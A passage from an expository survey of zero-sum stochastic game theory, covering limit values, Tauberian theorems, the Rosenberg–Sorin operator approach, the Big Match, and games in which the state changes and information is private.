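With finitely many known states, uniform convergence means convergence at every state. Fabien Gensbittel and Renault had proved that v_n converges in the Markov chain games described earlier, where both players have private information, and asked whether v_λ also converges. Ziliotto's theorem shows that it does, to the same limit. In *Tauberian theorem for value functions*, Khlopin (2016) derived the equivalence for two-player games in discrete and continuous time from the dynamic programming principle alone, without assumptions on strategies.

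If the values converge from only one starting state, the two limits can differ, even in a game with finitely many states, actions and signals. Ziliotto constructed a game with a hidden state in which Player 2 first chooses between two versions of the game. For each small λ, one version suits him throughout, and v_λ tends to 1/2. Over n stages, the current stage counts for more and more relative to the stages left, so neither version suits him throughout, and v_n stays above some number x > 1/2. Suppose we add a starting state in which Player 2 can either enter this game or concede a payoff of x at every stage. He enters when payoffs are discounted at a small rate but concedes x when the horizon is long and fixed, so from this state v_λ tends to 1/2 and v_n tends to x. This does not contradict the theorem, because the values do not converge at every belief about the hidden state.

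### Other stage weights

Now let the stages have any weights θ_m that add up to 1, and let v_θ be the value of the game with these weights. The strongest form of independence from the weights is that v_θ is close to the same function v whenever all the weights are small. We saw that this holds when the state is fixed and the players have private information. In *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, Ziliotto proved it for absorbing games with compact action sets and separately continuous payoffs and transitions.

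In some finite stochastic games, v_θ does not approach the limit of v_n even when every stage has a small weight. If the payoff alternates between 0 and 1 whatever the players do, v_n tends to 1/2. But with equal weights on the first k even-numbered stages, v_θ is 0 or 1, depending on the starting state, however large k is. Renault measures impatience by the total variation Σ|θ_{m+1} − θ_m|, which is 1/n in the n-stage game and λ in the discounted game, but 2 for these alternating weights.

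For one player and finitely many states, Renault and Xavier Venel proved that v_θ tends to the limit value whenever the total variation tends to 0. With two players this can fail. Ziliotto's example has an active state that pays 1 and another that pays 0. In each, both players have a safe action and a risky one:

- If both play safe, the state stays the same.
- If only one takes the risk, the game moves to the other active state.
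- If both take the risk, the current payoff becomes permanent.

Player 1 can also freeze the state for one stage, at a payoff of 0. From either active state, v_n tends to 1/2.

Another weight sequence gives weight n^(−4) to each stage in n³ blocks of n stages, with n⁵ stages of weight 0 between consecutive blocks. Its total variation is about 2/n. During the gaps, Player 1 can freeze the state without losing any payoff. If the game is in the state with payoff 0, he takes the risk with probability n^(−4) per stage until the game returns to the other state, then freezes it until the next block. During the blocks, he takes the risk with probability n^(−2). To spoil a fixed share of the blocks, Player 2 would have to take the risk about n³ times, which would almost certainly make the payoff of 1 permanent. So v_θ tends to 1 when the game starts in the state with payoff 1.

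Ziliotto also found that in a finite stochastic game of order s, v_θ tends to the limit value if Σ|θ_{m+1}^s − θ_m^s| tends to 0. The example has order 1/2, and the same condition with any exponent above 1/2 would not be enough.

If the weights never increase, we can treat stage m as having the discount rate θ_m/(θ_m + θ_{m+1} + …). If v_λ also has finite variation, then v_θ tends to the limit value as θ_1 goes to 0. Ziliotto proved that uniform convergence of v_n alone is enough for v_θ to tend to the same limit when the weights are made up of a bounded number of constant or discounted pieces. Without that bound, this can fail even for one player.

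In his example, the player can wait for as long as he likes, receiving 0 at each stage. If he stops after m stages, there is a small risk that all later payoffs are 0, and this risk falls extremely slowly as m grows. Otherwise he receives 1 for about m² stages and then starts again. In an n-stage game, he can wait about √n stages and then receive 1 almost until the end, so v_n tends to 1.

The stages now form N blocks, each with total weight 1/N, and the length of each block is the cube of the previous block's length. The weights never increase, and the largest tends to 0 as N grows. Cashing in before a block earns the player payoffs in at most a fraction 1/N of that block, so he has to cash in again during almost every block to earn much. The risk each time is at least of order 1/ln N, so he expects to succeed in only about ln N of the N blocks. His total payoff therefore tends to 0. This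 answered Renault's question of whether uniform convergence of v_n is enough for v_θ to have the same limit whenever the total variation of the weights tends to 0.

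## The operator approach: finding the limit from the one-stage game

The Tauberian theorems transfer convergence between v_λ and v_n, but they do not show that either family converges. Rosenberg and Sorin find the limit of both from the operator Φ(α, f), the value of a single stage in which the current payoff has weight α and the future, valued by f, has weight 1 − α. In a long game α is close to 0 at almost every stage, so the limit should depend only on how Φ(α, f) behaves near α = 0. Kohlberg's *Repeated Games with Absorbing States* (1974) had already proved that v_n converges in every finite absorbing game, and Rosenberg and Sorin generalize his approach. Their method does not use polynomials, so it can also handle infinitely many actions.

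### What non-expansiveness alone gives

The Shapley operator Ψ is non-expansive, meaning it never increases distances, and n·v_n = Ψ^n(0). Kohlberg and Neyman (1981), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Nonexpansive Mappings in Normed Linear Spaces*, showed that if Ψ is any non-expansive map on a complete normed space, then ‖v_n‖ and ‖v_λ‖ both converge to a, the infimum of ‖Ψ(f) − f‖ over all f.

To see that ‖v_n‖ cannot stay above a, note that n applications of Ψ move f by at most n·‖Ψ(f) − f‖, and that Ψ^n(0) stays within ‖f‖ of Ψ^n(f). Hence

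‖n·v_n‖ ≤ n·‖Ψ(f) − f‖ + 2‖f‖,

and we can divide by n and choose f to make ‖Ψ(f) − f‖ close to a.

For the lower bound, Kohlberg and Neyman use the point x_r at which Ψ(x_r) = (1+r)·x_r. The vector r·x_r equals Ψ(x_r) − x_r, so its norm is at least a. It is also the discounted value for λ = r/(1+r). Non-expansiveness and the triangle inequality give, for every x,

‖Ψ(x) − x_r‖ ≤ ‖x − x_r‖ − a + 2r·‖Ψ(x)‖.

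For small r, each application of Ψ therefore reduces the distance to x_r by almost a. After n applications, a sequence that starts at 0 is almost n·a closer to x_r, so it is at least that far from 0. Letting r go to 0 gives ‖n·v_n‖ ≥ n·a.

In a game, the norm is the largest absolute value over all states. If we add a constant to make every payoff positive, the theorem implies that the highest value over all starting states converges, and by symmetry the lowest value also converges.

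With one informed player, this is enough to prove that v_n(p) converges for every p. Sorin, in *New Approaches and Recent Advances in Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, credits Mertens with a proof based on the convergence of norms. Subtracting a number z^k from every payoff in state k changes the n-stage value to v_n(p) − Σ p^k·z^k. The maximum of this function over p converges for every choice of z. These maxima determine a concave function, as in the dual game, so v_n converges.

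In general, the highest and lowest values do not determine the others. Consider the map on the plane that sends (x, y) to (t, ½·t·sin(log t)), where t = |x| + 1. It is non-expansive in the maximum norm. Applying it n times to 0 and dividing by n gives (1, ½·sin(log n)), whose maximum norm is always 1 but whose second coordinate keeps oscillating. For maps that are non-expansive in the Euclidean norm, such averages always converge, and Kohlberg and Neyman characterize the norms that have this property.

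The map in this example is not a Shapley operator, because adding a constant to both coordinates does not add the same constant to the result, and raising x can lower the second coordinate of the result. The rest of the method relies on the two properties this map lacks.

### An equation with too many solutions

Suppose that v_λ converges uniformly to f along some sequence of discount rates that tends to 0. Since Φ is continuous, the equation v_λ = Φ(λ, v_λ) becomes

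f = Φ(0, f).

The same holds for uniform limits of v_n, because v_n − v_{n−1} tends to 0. In the game with value Φ(0, f), which Sorin calls the projective game, the payoff is just the expected value of f at the next state. The equation means that each player can prevent the expected value of f from moving in the opponent's favour. Since stage payoffs do not enter the equation, many functions usually satisfy it, and in a game with only one state every number does.

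The Big Match, which David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1968, shows what is missing. It has one active state:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, absorbing | 0, absorbing |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 tries to guess the column. Top is a guess of Left, Bottom is a guess of Right, and a correct guess earns 1.

If f is the worth of continuing, the one-stage game has rows (1, 0) and ((1−α)f, α + (1−α)f). For f between 0 and 1, Player 1's optimal probability of Top is α/(1+α), and the value is

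Φ(α, f) = (α + (1−α)f)/(1+α).

At α = 0 this equals f, so every number from 0 to 1 solves the equation. For α > 0, however,

Φ(α, f) − f = α(1−2f)/(1+α).

An additional stage lowers any level above 1/2 and raises any level below 1/2. At f = 1/2 the difference is 0 for every α. Since v_1 = 1/2, we have v_n = 1/2 for every n, and v_λ = 1/2 for every λ.

### The derived game

We can find the direction of this pull without computing Φ(α, f) for positive α. Write E f for the expected value of f at the next state. The payoff in the one-stage game is

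α·g + (1−α)·E f = E f + α·(g − E f).

When α is very small, a player who gives up a fixed amount of E f cannot make up for it through the second term. Each player must therefore play almost optimally in the projective game, and chooses among the almost optimal strategies to improve g − E f. In the derived game, the payoff is g − E f, and both players may use only strategies that are optimal at α = 0. Its value φ(f) is the right derivative of Φ(α, f) at α = 0.

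The proof extends a 1956 result of H. D. Mills on matrix games. Let x_α be an optimal strategy of Player 1 at weight α, and let y be an optimal strategy of Player 2 at weight 0. Against y, the strategy x_α earns at least Φ(α, f) at weight α and at most Φ(0, f) at weight 0. The two payoffs differ by α·(g − E f), so

(g − E f)(x_α, y) ≥ [Φ(α, f) − Φ(0, f)]/α.

The strategy set is compact, so the strategies x_α have a limit point as α goes to 0. By continuity, this limit point is optimal in the projective game and secures at least the upper limit of the right-hand side in the derived game. Similarly, Player 2 can keep the payoff at or below the lower limit, so the derivative exists and equals φ(f).

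In the Big Match with f strictly between 0 and 1, Player 1 may not play Top in the derived game, because Right would then reduce the level from f to 0. Player 2 may play Left with probability at most f, since otherwise Top would raise the level. Player 1 therefore plays Bottom, and Player 2 plays Left as often as allowed. The stage payoff is 1 − f, and

φ(f) = (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f.

Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* gives another example in which every level from 0 to 1 solves the equation. (Top, Left) gives payoff a and (Bottom, Right) gives payoff b, with b between 0 and 1, and play continues after either. (Top, Right) absorbs at 0 and (Bottom, Left) absorbs at 1. For every f strictly between 0 and 1, Bottom and Right are the only optimal actions in the projective game, so φ(f) = b − f. The limit value is b for every a.

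If Φ(0, f) differs from f at some state, the projective game already shows which way the level moves. To cover all cases, let

φ*(f) = lim [Φ(α, f) − f]/α as α goes to 0.

At each state, φ*(f) equals φ(f) if Φ(0, f) = f. It is +∞ if Φ(0, f) > f, and −∞ if Φ(0, f) < f.

### From one stage to long games

Suppose that for some δ ≥ 0 and some ε_0 > 0, a function f satisfies

Φ(ε, f) ≤ f + δε for all ε between 0 and ε_0.

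Rosenberg and Sorin prove that the upper limits of v_n and v_λ are then at most f + δ.

Let h = f + δ. Adding δ to the continuation payoff adds (1−ε)δ to the value of the one-stage game, so

Φ(ε, h) = Φ(ε, f) + (1−ε)δ ≤ f + δε + (1−ε)δ = h.

For λ < ε_0, applying Φ(λ, ·) repeatedly to h never gives more than h, because Φ is monotone in the continuation payoff. The iterates converge to v_λ, because Φ(λ, ·) is a contraction. Hence v_λ ≤ h.

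For the n-stage values, choose N > 1/ε_0 and a number c ≥ 0 with v_N ≤ h + c. Then

v_{N+1} = Φ(1/(N+1), v_N) ≤ Φ(1/(N+1), h + c) ≤ h + c·N/(N+1).

Repeating this step gives v_n ≤ h + c·N/n for every n ≥ N, and the last term tends to 0.

Exchanging the players' roles gives the corresponding lower bound, so if Φ(ε, f) ≥ f − δε for all small ε, the lower limits of v_n and v_λ are at least f − δ. Therefore v_n and v_λ converge uniformly to f if, as δ goes to 0, functions satisfying the upper-bound condition and functions satisfying the lower-bound condition both come arbitrarily close to f. The upper bound on v_λ also extends to other stage weights, provided that each stage has at most a share ε_0 of the remaining weight.

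With finitely many states, we can check these conditions using φ*. If φ*(f) ≤ 0 at every state, then for each δ > 0 and each state, the inequality Φ(ε, f) ≤ f + δε holds for all ε below some positive threshold. The smallest of these finitely many thresholds gives an ε_0 that works at every state. If there are infinitely many states, the thresholds may have no positive lower bound.

### The maximum principle

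To show that the two kinds of bounds leave room for at most one limit, take two functions f_1 and f_2 and a state k at which f_2 − f_1 is largest. Suppose that this largest difference d is positive. Since f_2 ≤ f_1 + d everywhere,

Φ(α, f_2)(k) ≤ Φ(α, f_1 + d)(k) = Φ(α, f_1)(k) + (1−α)d.

Now subtract f_2(k) = f_1(k) + d from both sides and divide by α:

[Φ(α, f_1)(k) − f_1(k)]/α ≥ [Φ(α, f_2)(k) − f_2(k)]/α + d.

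If φ*(f_1) ≤ 0 and φ*(f_2) ≥ 0 at every state, this is impossible. As α goes to 0, the left-hand side tends to at most 0, while the right-hand side tends to at least d. So f_1 ≥ f_2 everywhere.

The argument requires a state at which the difference is largest, which exists if the state space is compact and the functions are continuous. Under these conditions, at most one function can be a uniform limit both of continuous functions with φ* ≤ 0 and of continuous functions with φ* ≥ 0. With infinitely many states, one still has to show that every limit point of the values is a uniform limit of both kinds.

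### Absorbing games with compact action sets

In an absorbing game the payoffs in the absorbing states are fixed, so f is a single number, the level in the active state. The maximum principle then gives

φ*(f_1) − φ*(f_2) ≥ f_2 − f_1 whenever f_2 > f_1.

So φ* is strictly decreasing. It is negative if f exceeds every payoff and positive if f is below every payoff, so it changes sign at exactly one number W. Every f > W is an upper bound for the limits of v_n and v_λ, and every f < W is a lower bound, so both families converge to W.

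Rosenberg and Sorin prove this for compact action sets, with payoffs and transition probabilities that are continuous in each player's action. To see the difference from the algebraic method, change the Big Match so that Player 2 chooses a number y between 0 and 1. Top absorbs at y, and Bottom pays e^(−y) and lets play continue. If f is strictly between 0 and 1, Player 1 must play Bottom in the derived game, and Player 2 must keep the average of y at or below f. Since e^(−y) is convex and decreasing, Player 2 does best to choose y = f, which gives

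φ(f) = e^(−f) − f.

The sign changes at W ≈ 0.567, the solution of W = e^(−W). The payoff is not a polynomial in y, and W is transcendental by Lindemann's theorem.

At W, φ* need not be 0. In the square-root game discussed earlier, the projective game has rows (f, 0) and (0, 1) and value f/(1+f) for f ≥ 0, so the only solution of Φ(0, f) = f is the limit value, 0. At f = 0, Player 2 must play Left, Player 1 replies with Top, and φ*(0) = 1. Since φ* is −∞ for every f > 0, its sign still changes at 0. The inequality Φ(ε, f) ≤ f holds exactly when √ε ≤ f/(1−f), so it gives f as an upper bound on v_λ only for discount rates λ below roughly f², which is why v_λ is of order √λ.

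Rida Laraki later expressed W as the value of a game that the players play only once, in *Explicit formulas for repeated games with absorbing states* (2010). Let q(i,j) be the probability of absorption after the actions i and j, and let r(i,j) be this probability times the absorbing payoff. Player 1 chooses a mixed action x and non-negative numbers a_i, and Player 2 chooses y and b_j. The payoff is

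[g(x,y) + r(a,y) + r(x,b)] / [1 + q(a,y) + q(x,b)],

where each function is extended linearly to weighted combinations of actions. The number a_i describes an action that Player 1 plays with a small probability of about λ·a_i per stage. In the Big Match, let Player 1 choose Bottom for x and give Top the number 1. If Player 2 plays Left with probability t, the payoff is ((1−t) + t)/(1+1) = 1/2. This corresponds to playing Top with probability close to λ in the discounted game.

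Mertens, Neyman and Rosenberg (2009), in *Absorbing Games with Compact Action Spaces*, used the sign of φ* to prove that these games also have a uniform value. For every δ > 0, W − δ satisfies Φ(λ, W − δ) ≥ W − δ for all small λ. Mertens and Neyman's strategy works with any function of λ that satisfies this inequality and has finite variation. A constant has no variation, so W − δ can replace v_λ in the strategy.

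For the Big Match, this gives a rule in which Player 1 keeps a score s and plays Top with probability 1/(s²+1). The score rises by slightly more than 1/2 when Player 2 plays Right and falls by slightly less than 1/2 when he plays Left, but it never goes below a large minimum. So Player 1 is more likely to play Top when Player 2 has often played Left.

No rule that depends only on the stage number can guarantee more than 0. If such a rule is certain to play Top eventually, Player 2 can play Right at every stage, and the game absorbs at 0. Otherwise, there is a stage after which the rule is very unlikely ever to play Top. Player 2 can play Right until that stage and Left afterwards, which keeps the long-run average payoff close to 0.

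The method also covers recursive games with finitely many states and compact action sets. In a recursive game, every payoff is 0 until absorption, so g = 0 and the derived value is −f wherever Φ(0, f) = f. A function f therefore satisfies φ*(f) ≤ 0 exactly when Φ(0, f) ≤ f everywhere and f ≥ 0 wherever Φ(0, f) = f. In 1957, Hugh Everett showed that such functions and their counterparts for Player 1 come arbitrarily close to the value of the infinite game in which only the eventual absorbing payoff counts. Sorin concludes that v_n and v_λ converge to this value.

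With infinitely many states, this equality can fail. In Sorin's example, a single player chooses a number and counts down from it to an absorbing payoff of −1. Every play eventually reaches −1, but a player who chooses a number larger than n receives 0 in each of the first n stages. From the starting state, v_n and v_λ therefore tend to 0, while the infinite game has value −1.

### Private information on both sides

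If both players have private information, the state is the pair of posteriors (p,q), and the relevant functions f are continuous, concave in p and convex in q. Every such f satisfies Φ(0, f) = f. If Player 2 ignores l, Player 1 can change only p, and by Jensen's inequality this cannot raise the expected value of f. Similarly, if Player 1 ignores k, Player 2 can change only q and cannot lower the expected value. Ignoring private information is therefore always optimal in the projective game, and a player has reason to use it only to improve the current stage payoff.

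Suppose that f is strictly concave in p and strictly convex in q. Any revelation then costs the player who makes it, so both players must ignore their information in the derived game. This leaves the average table with f subtracted from every entry, and

φ(f) = u − f.

Where f is linear in p, Player 1 can reveal information without lowering the level, and the derived game is harder to describe. Rosenberg and Sorin avoid this difficulty by adding a small function to f. They require φ(f + h) ≤ 0 for every positive, continuous, concave function h of p that makes f + h strictly concave in p. The corresponding condition for Player 2 is φ(f − h) ≥ 0 for every positive, continuous, concave function h of q that makes f − h strictly convex in q. Since h can be arbitrarily small, the maximum principle implies that at most one f satisfies both conditions.

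Now let w be a limit point of v_λ as λ goes to 0. Limit points exist, and the convergence to them is uniform, because v_λ changes by at most M times the change in beliefs. Suppose that w violates the first condition, so that φ(w + h) > 0 at some (p,q). Player 1 then has a good reply to every one-stage strategy y of Player 2:

- If y is clearly not optimal in the projective game for w + h, Player 1 has a reply that raises the expected value of w + h by a fixed amount. Since h is concave, its expected value cannot rise, so the increase must come from w. For small λ, this outweighs any loss in today's payoff.
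- If y is optimal or nearly so, Player 1 can ignore k and earn a stage payoff that exceeds w(p,q) by a fixed amount. Because v_λ is convex in q, its expected value at the next stage is no lower than it is now.

In both cases, Player 1 earns more than v_λ(p,q) in the one-stage game with continuation v_λ. This is a contradiction, because Player 2 has an optimal strategy that holds him to v_λ(p,q). The same argument for Player 2 shows that w also satisfies the second condition. Therefore v_λ has only one limit point, and it converges.

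For v_n, Rosenberg and Sorin suppose that the upper and lower limits differ and choose a belief where the gap is largest after a small perturbation. The maximum principle implies that the derived value is positive for the lower function or negative for the upper one. In the first case, v_{n+1} exceeds v_n at this belief whenever v_n is close to its lower limit. Because the steps between successive values shrink to 0, the sequence could never come back down to that limit. The second case is symmetric, so v_n converges, and the earlier argument shows that its limit satisfies both conditions. Ziliotto's Tauberian theorem now shows directly that v_n converges because v_λ does.

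Laraki found a shorter way to identify the limit, which Laraki and Sorin describe. Call p extreme for w(·,q) if no splitting of p into other beliefs has w(p,q) as its average value. Let x_λ be optimal for Player 1 in the one-stage game with continuation v_λ, and let Player 2 play a fixed column j whatever l is. Then

v_λ(p,q) ≤ λ·g(x_λ, j) + (1−λ)·E v_λ(p′,q) ≤ λ·g(x_λ, j) + (1−λ)·v_λ(p,q),

where p′ is the new posterior. Hence v_λ(p,q) ≤ g(x_λ, j). As λ goes to 0, the strategies x_λ have a limit point that is optimal in the projective game for w. If p is extreme, this strategy must ignore k. It guarantees at least w(p,q) against every column of the average table, so w(p,q) ≤ u(p,q). Similarly, w ≥ u wherever q is extreme for w(p,·).

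Only one continuous function that is concave in p and convex in q can have both properties. If there were two, w_1 and w_2, we could label them so that w_1 − w_2 is positive somewhere. Let (p,q) be an extreme point of the convex hull of the set where this difference is largest. If p were not extreme for w_1, then w_1 would be linear on a segment through p. Along this segment, w_1 − w_2 would be convex and largest at an interior point, and hence constant, so (p,q) could not be an extreme point. In the same way, q must be extreme for w_2. But then w_1 ≤ u ≤ w_2 at (p,q), which contradicts w_1 − w_2 being positive there.

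These inequalities are equivalent to the Mertens-Zamir equations. If w ≤ u at every extreme p, then min(u, w) = w at those points. Every other p is an average of extreme points, and w at p is the same average of its values at those points, so w ≤ Cav_p min(u, w). The opposite inequality holds because w is concave in p. The equation for Vex_q follows in the same way.

We can check the first inequality in the earlier example where the limit is −1/8 at the uniform prior. For q = 1/2, the limit rises linearly from −1/2 at p = 0 to −1/8 at p = 3/8, stays constant until p = 5/8, and then falls linearly to −1/2 at p = 1. The extreme points are 0, 3/8, 5/8 and 1, and the limit equals u at all four.

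### Where the criteria fail

The proofs above depend on finding upper and lower bounds that are arbitrarily close. In absorbing games this works because levels are numbers and φ* is strictly decreasing. In games with private information, the values change slowly with beliefs, and Jensen's inequality shows which strategies are optimal in the projective game. A general stochastic game may have neither advantage.

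The bounds can fail to meet even when the values clearly converge. In the earlier example, the game always alternates between a first state with payoff 0 and a second with payoff 1, so v_n and v_λ tend to 1/2. The condition φ*(f) ≤ 0 requires f(2) ≤ f(1) and f(1) ≤ f(2), so f must be a constant c. The derived values are then −c in the first state and 1 − c in the second, so c must be at least 1. Similarly, φ*(f) ≥ 0 requires f to be a constant of at most 0. The criteria therefore show only that the limit lies between 0 and 1.

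The discounted values in this example are (1−λ)/(2−λ) and 1/(2−λ), which differ by about λ/2. A fixed function f cannot reproduce a difference that shrinks with λ. Treating every two stages as one removes the problem, because each pair of stages has an average payoff of 1/2 from either state. Laraki and Sorin report that Vigeral found a stochastic game in which the bounds for Ψ do not meet, but the bounds for m successive stages do when m is large enough. They suggest using the operator approach with repeated applications of Ψ when the state can change and the players also have private information.

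Vigeral also studied games in which one player controls the transitions. If this is Player 1, each of his mixed actions guarantees an amount that depends linearly on the continuation payoff f. The value Ψ(f) is the maximum of these amounts, so it is convex in f. Vigeral proved that v_n and v_λ then each have at most one limit point. They therefore converge if the values form a relatively compact family, meaning that every sequence of them has a uniformly convergent subsequence.

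Vigeral's game has compact action sets but no limit value, so no proof of convergence can cover all games with compact action sets. Its operator is monotone, non-expansive and continuous, but the game has more than one active state, so φ* no longer compares single numbers.

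## Games with both a changing state and private information

The convergence proofs for fixed hidden states rely on a limit to how far beliefs can move, and those for known changing states rely on a finite list of polynomial inequalities. Neither argument is enough by itself if the state changes and one player knows more about it than the other. In 1984 and 1985, Sorin studied some of the simplest games of this kind, which are versions of the Big Match (a game in which one player's move can end play) where only Player 1 knows the payoffs.

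### The Big Match with hidden payoffs

Sorin, in *“Big Match” with Lack of Information on One Side (Part I)*, lets chance pick state a with probability p and state b otherwise, and tells only Player 1 the result. Both players see the moves but not the payoffs. If Player 1 plays Top, the current payoff becomes permanent. Laraki (2010), in *Irreversible Games with Incomplete Information*, takes the following example from Sorin's paper:

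| | a, Left | a, Right | b, Left | b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (absorbing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers come from the coin-toss example. Without absorption, the limit value would be Cav u(p) = p(1−p), which is 1/4 at p = 1/2.

In state b, Player 1 always plays Bottom, because Top would give him 0 forever. In state a, he can earn something only by playing Top when Player 2 plays Left, and he then gets 1 at every remaining stage. The longer he plays Bottom, the higher the probability Player 2 assigns to state b.

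We can find v_n exactly. Suppose r stages remain, and let α_r be the probability that the state is a and Player 1 plays Top at this stage. If Player 2 plays Left, this adds r·α_r to the expected total payoff. If he plays Right, Player 1 instead gets 1 in state b, which adds 1−p. Player 2 can hold the addition to the smaller of these two amounts, so

n·v_n(p) = max of Σ_r min(r·α_r, 1−p), where the α_r add up to at most p.

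Top is worth more at an early stage, but Player 1 gains nothing by setting α_r above (1−p)/r. He therefore chooses α_r = (1−p)/r from the first stage until he has used up the probability p. At p = 1/2, the values v_1, v_2 and v_3 are 1/2, 3/8 and 13/36, and v_100 is about 0.3176.

### A game on the interval from 0 to 1

To find the limit for every game of this type, Sorin places stage m of the n-stage game at time (m−1)/n. Until Player 1 plays Top, Player 2 has seen him play only Bottom, and the players can choose their moves by the clock alone. In the continuous-time game, Player 1 chooses for each state k the probability ρ_k(t) of having played Top by time t. Player 2 chooses the probability f(t) of playing Left at time t. If Player 1 plays Top at time t, this fixes the payoff for the remaining share 1−t of the game. In the example ρ_b = 0, and the expected payoff is

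p·∫(1−t)·f(t) dρ_a(t) + (1−p)·∫(1−f(t)) dt.

Sorin proved that the continuous-time game has a value and that v_n converges to it. The value exists by Sion's minimax theorem, because the payoff is linear in each player's choice and the possible functions ρ_k form a compact set in a suitable topology. Each player can then adapt a nearly optimal continuous-time strategy to the n-stage game. At stage m, Player 1 plays Top with the probability by which ρ_k rises over the corresponding interval of length 1/n, and Player 2 plays Left with probability f((m−1)/n), where f is a continuous function. The errors vanish as n grows. If we place stage m of the discounted game at time 1−(1−λ)^(m−1), the same argument shows that v_λ has the same limit.

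In the example, Player 1 can make the payoff independent of f for as long as p(1−t)·dρ_a = (1−p)·dt. This gives

ρ_a(t) = −((1−p)/p)·ln(1−t),

which reaches 1 at time t* = 1 − exp(−p/(1−p)). If play continues after t*, the state must be b, and Player 2 plays Left until the end. Player 1 therefore secures (1−p)·t*. Player 2 can hold him to this amount by choosing f(t) = (1−t*)/(1−t) up to time t* and playing Left afterwards, since all times up to t* are then equally good for Top. Hence

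lim v_n(p) = (1−p)·(1 − exp(−p/(1−p))).

At p = 1/2 the limit is (1−1/e)/2 ≈ 0.316, which is transcendental. Finite stochastic games with known states and rational data always have algebraic limit values. If the state is fixed and only one player knows it, the limit is Cav u, which is an algebraic function of p. When a game has both a changing state and private information, the limit need not be algebraic. The algebraic proof also fails, because each belief acts as a separate state and there are infinitely many beliefs.

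### No value for the infinite game

Sorin also proved that the maxmin and the minmax exist in these games. The maxmin equals lim v_n, but the minmax equals v_1, the value of a single stage. In the example at p = 1/2, they are about 0.316 and 0.5, so the infinitely repeated game has no value.

Player 2 can guarantee v_1 by using an optimal one-stage mixture at every stage, because the timing of Player 1's Top then makes no difference. To defend v_1 in the example, Player 1 uses what he knows about Player 2's strategy. In state a, he waits for a stage at which Left is almost as likely as it ever becomes, and then plays Top. In state b, he always plays Bottom. If the highest probability of Left is ℓ, he gets at least about p·ℓ + (1−p)(1−ℓ), which is never below min(p, 1−p) = v_1(p).

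Guaranteeing lim v_n with a single strategy is harder for Player 1, because he cannot time Top without knowing the length of the game. Sorin shows that the continuous-time game has optimal strategies for which the expected payoff is the same at every moment. Player 1 can then use the frequency of Left to time Top. In the example at p = 1/2, if the state is a, he draws a secret level between 1/e and 1, which is at most s with probability 1 + ln s. He then follows a Big Match strategy that makes Top very likely once the frequency of Left exceeds this level. If Player 2 slowly raises the frequency to s, Player 1's payoff is about s − 1/e in state a and 1 − s in state b, which average to (1 − 1/e)/2 for every s between 1/e and 1.

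In *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on One Side (Part II)*, Sorin instead lets the uninformed player, Player 2, end the game by playing Left, which is absorbing. Both lim v_n and the maxmin then equal Cav u. The lower bound follows from splitting, as before, but the upper bound needs a new argument. If Player 2 plays Left at a stage where Player 1 uses a lot of information, Player 2 suffers the resulting loss at every later stage too, so he plays Right whenever his belief is about to change substantially.

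The expected squared changes in Player 2's belief have a bounded sum, so at most n^(3/4) stages have an expected squared change above order n^(−3/4). At each of the other stages, the conditional expected squared change exceeds order n^(−1/2) with probability at most n^(−1/4). Player 2 can therefore play Left only when his belief moves by at most order n^(−1/4) on average. The permanent loss is then also of order n^(−1/4), and Sorin concludes that v_n exceeds Cav u by at most this order, compared with n^(−1/2) without absorption.

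The minmax can again differ from lim v_n. If we keep the payoffs of the example but make Left absorbing instead of Top, Sorin's formula for the minmax gives p·(1 − exp(−(1−p)/p)). At p = 1/2, the results are:

| Who can end the game | Maxmin | lim v_n | Minmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Player 1 (informed) | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.500 |
| Player 2 (uninformed) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.316 |

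### Comparing the possible limits

In most games with private information, players have to react to what they observe, and the continuous-time game is harder to write down and solve. Laraki, Sorin and Pierre Cardaliaguet developed a method that does not require solving it. They show that the values have limit points, that these limit points satisfy certain inequalities, and that only one function satisfies these inequalities. Sorin (2016) notes in *Limit value of dynamic zero-sum games with vanishing stage duration* that the tools are much the same as for differential games, in which the players control a differential equation.

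The method is easiest to see for a fixed state with independent private information on both sides. Let W_n(t,p,q) be the expected payoff from time t onwards, where the whole game has weight 1. Then W_n(0,p,q) = v_n(p,q) and W_n(1,p,q) = 0.

The first step is to show that limit points exist. A change in beliefs changes W_n by at most M times its size, and a single stage changes W_n by at most M/n, so by Ascoli's theorem every subsequence of W_n has a uniformly convergent subsequence. This step needs bounded payoffs, a compact set of beliefs and bounds that do not depend on n.

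The second step finds two inequalities that every limit point W must satisfy. Suppose that p is extreme for W(t,·,q), meaning that Player 1 cannot split p without lowering the value. In a long game, his optimal move at time t must then reveal almost nothing. If Player 2 also ignores his information, he can hold the current payoff to about u(p,q). The value of the rest of the game therefore cannot fall faster than this:

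∂W/∂t + u(p,q) ≥ 0.

If q is extreme for W(t,p,·), the opposite inequality holds. Where W has no derivative in t, the inequalities apply to smooth functions that touch W from above or below. This step requires knowing what a player can earn without revealing information. In the discounted game, W is (1−t)·w, where w is a limit point of v_λ, and the inequalities become w ≤ u and w ≥ u, as in Laraki's argument for the discounted values.

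The last step compares two limit points W_1 and W_2. If W_1 > W_2 somewhere, then for small ε > 0 the function W_1 − W_2 + εt reaches its maximum at some time t < 1, because both limit points are 0 at t = 1. As in the discounted case, we can choose beliefs (p,q) at this maximum with p extreme for W_1 and q extreme for W_2. The inequalities then give ∂W_1/∂t ≥ −u ≥ ∂W_2/∂t, so W_1 − W_2 + εt is still increasing in t at its maximum, which is impossible. If the derivatives do not exist, we compare the two functions at slightly different times. The comparison needs compactness, concavity in p, convexity in q and a common value at t = 1. It shows that there is only one limit point, so v_n converges.

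### When rare actions matter

Laraki tried to extend the method to irreversible games, in which play never returns to a known state after leaving it. Each player also has a fixed private type, which affects the payoffs. Laraki works backwards from the states that play can reach last, so for any given state, the limits in all later states are already known. Any chance of leaving the state reduces the difference between two possible limits, so where this difference is largest, play stays in the state and the extreme-point argument still works.

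The first step also carries over. Laraki proved that the discounted values change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in beliefs, which answered a question Dinah Rosenberg had left open. If the prior changes from p_1 to p_2, one can keep the probabilities of the actions fixed and adjust the posteriors so that they move by exactly ‖p_1 − p_2‖ on average.

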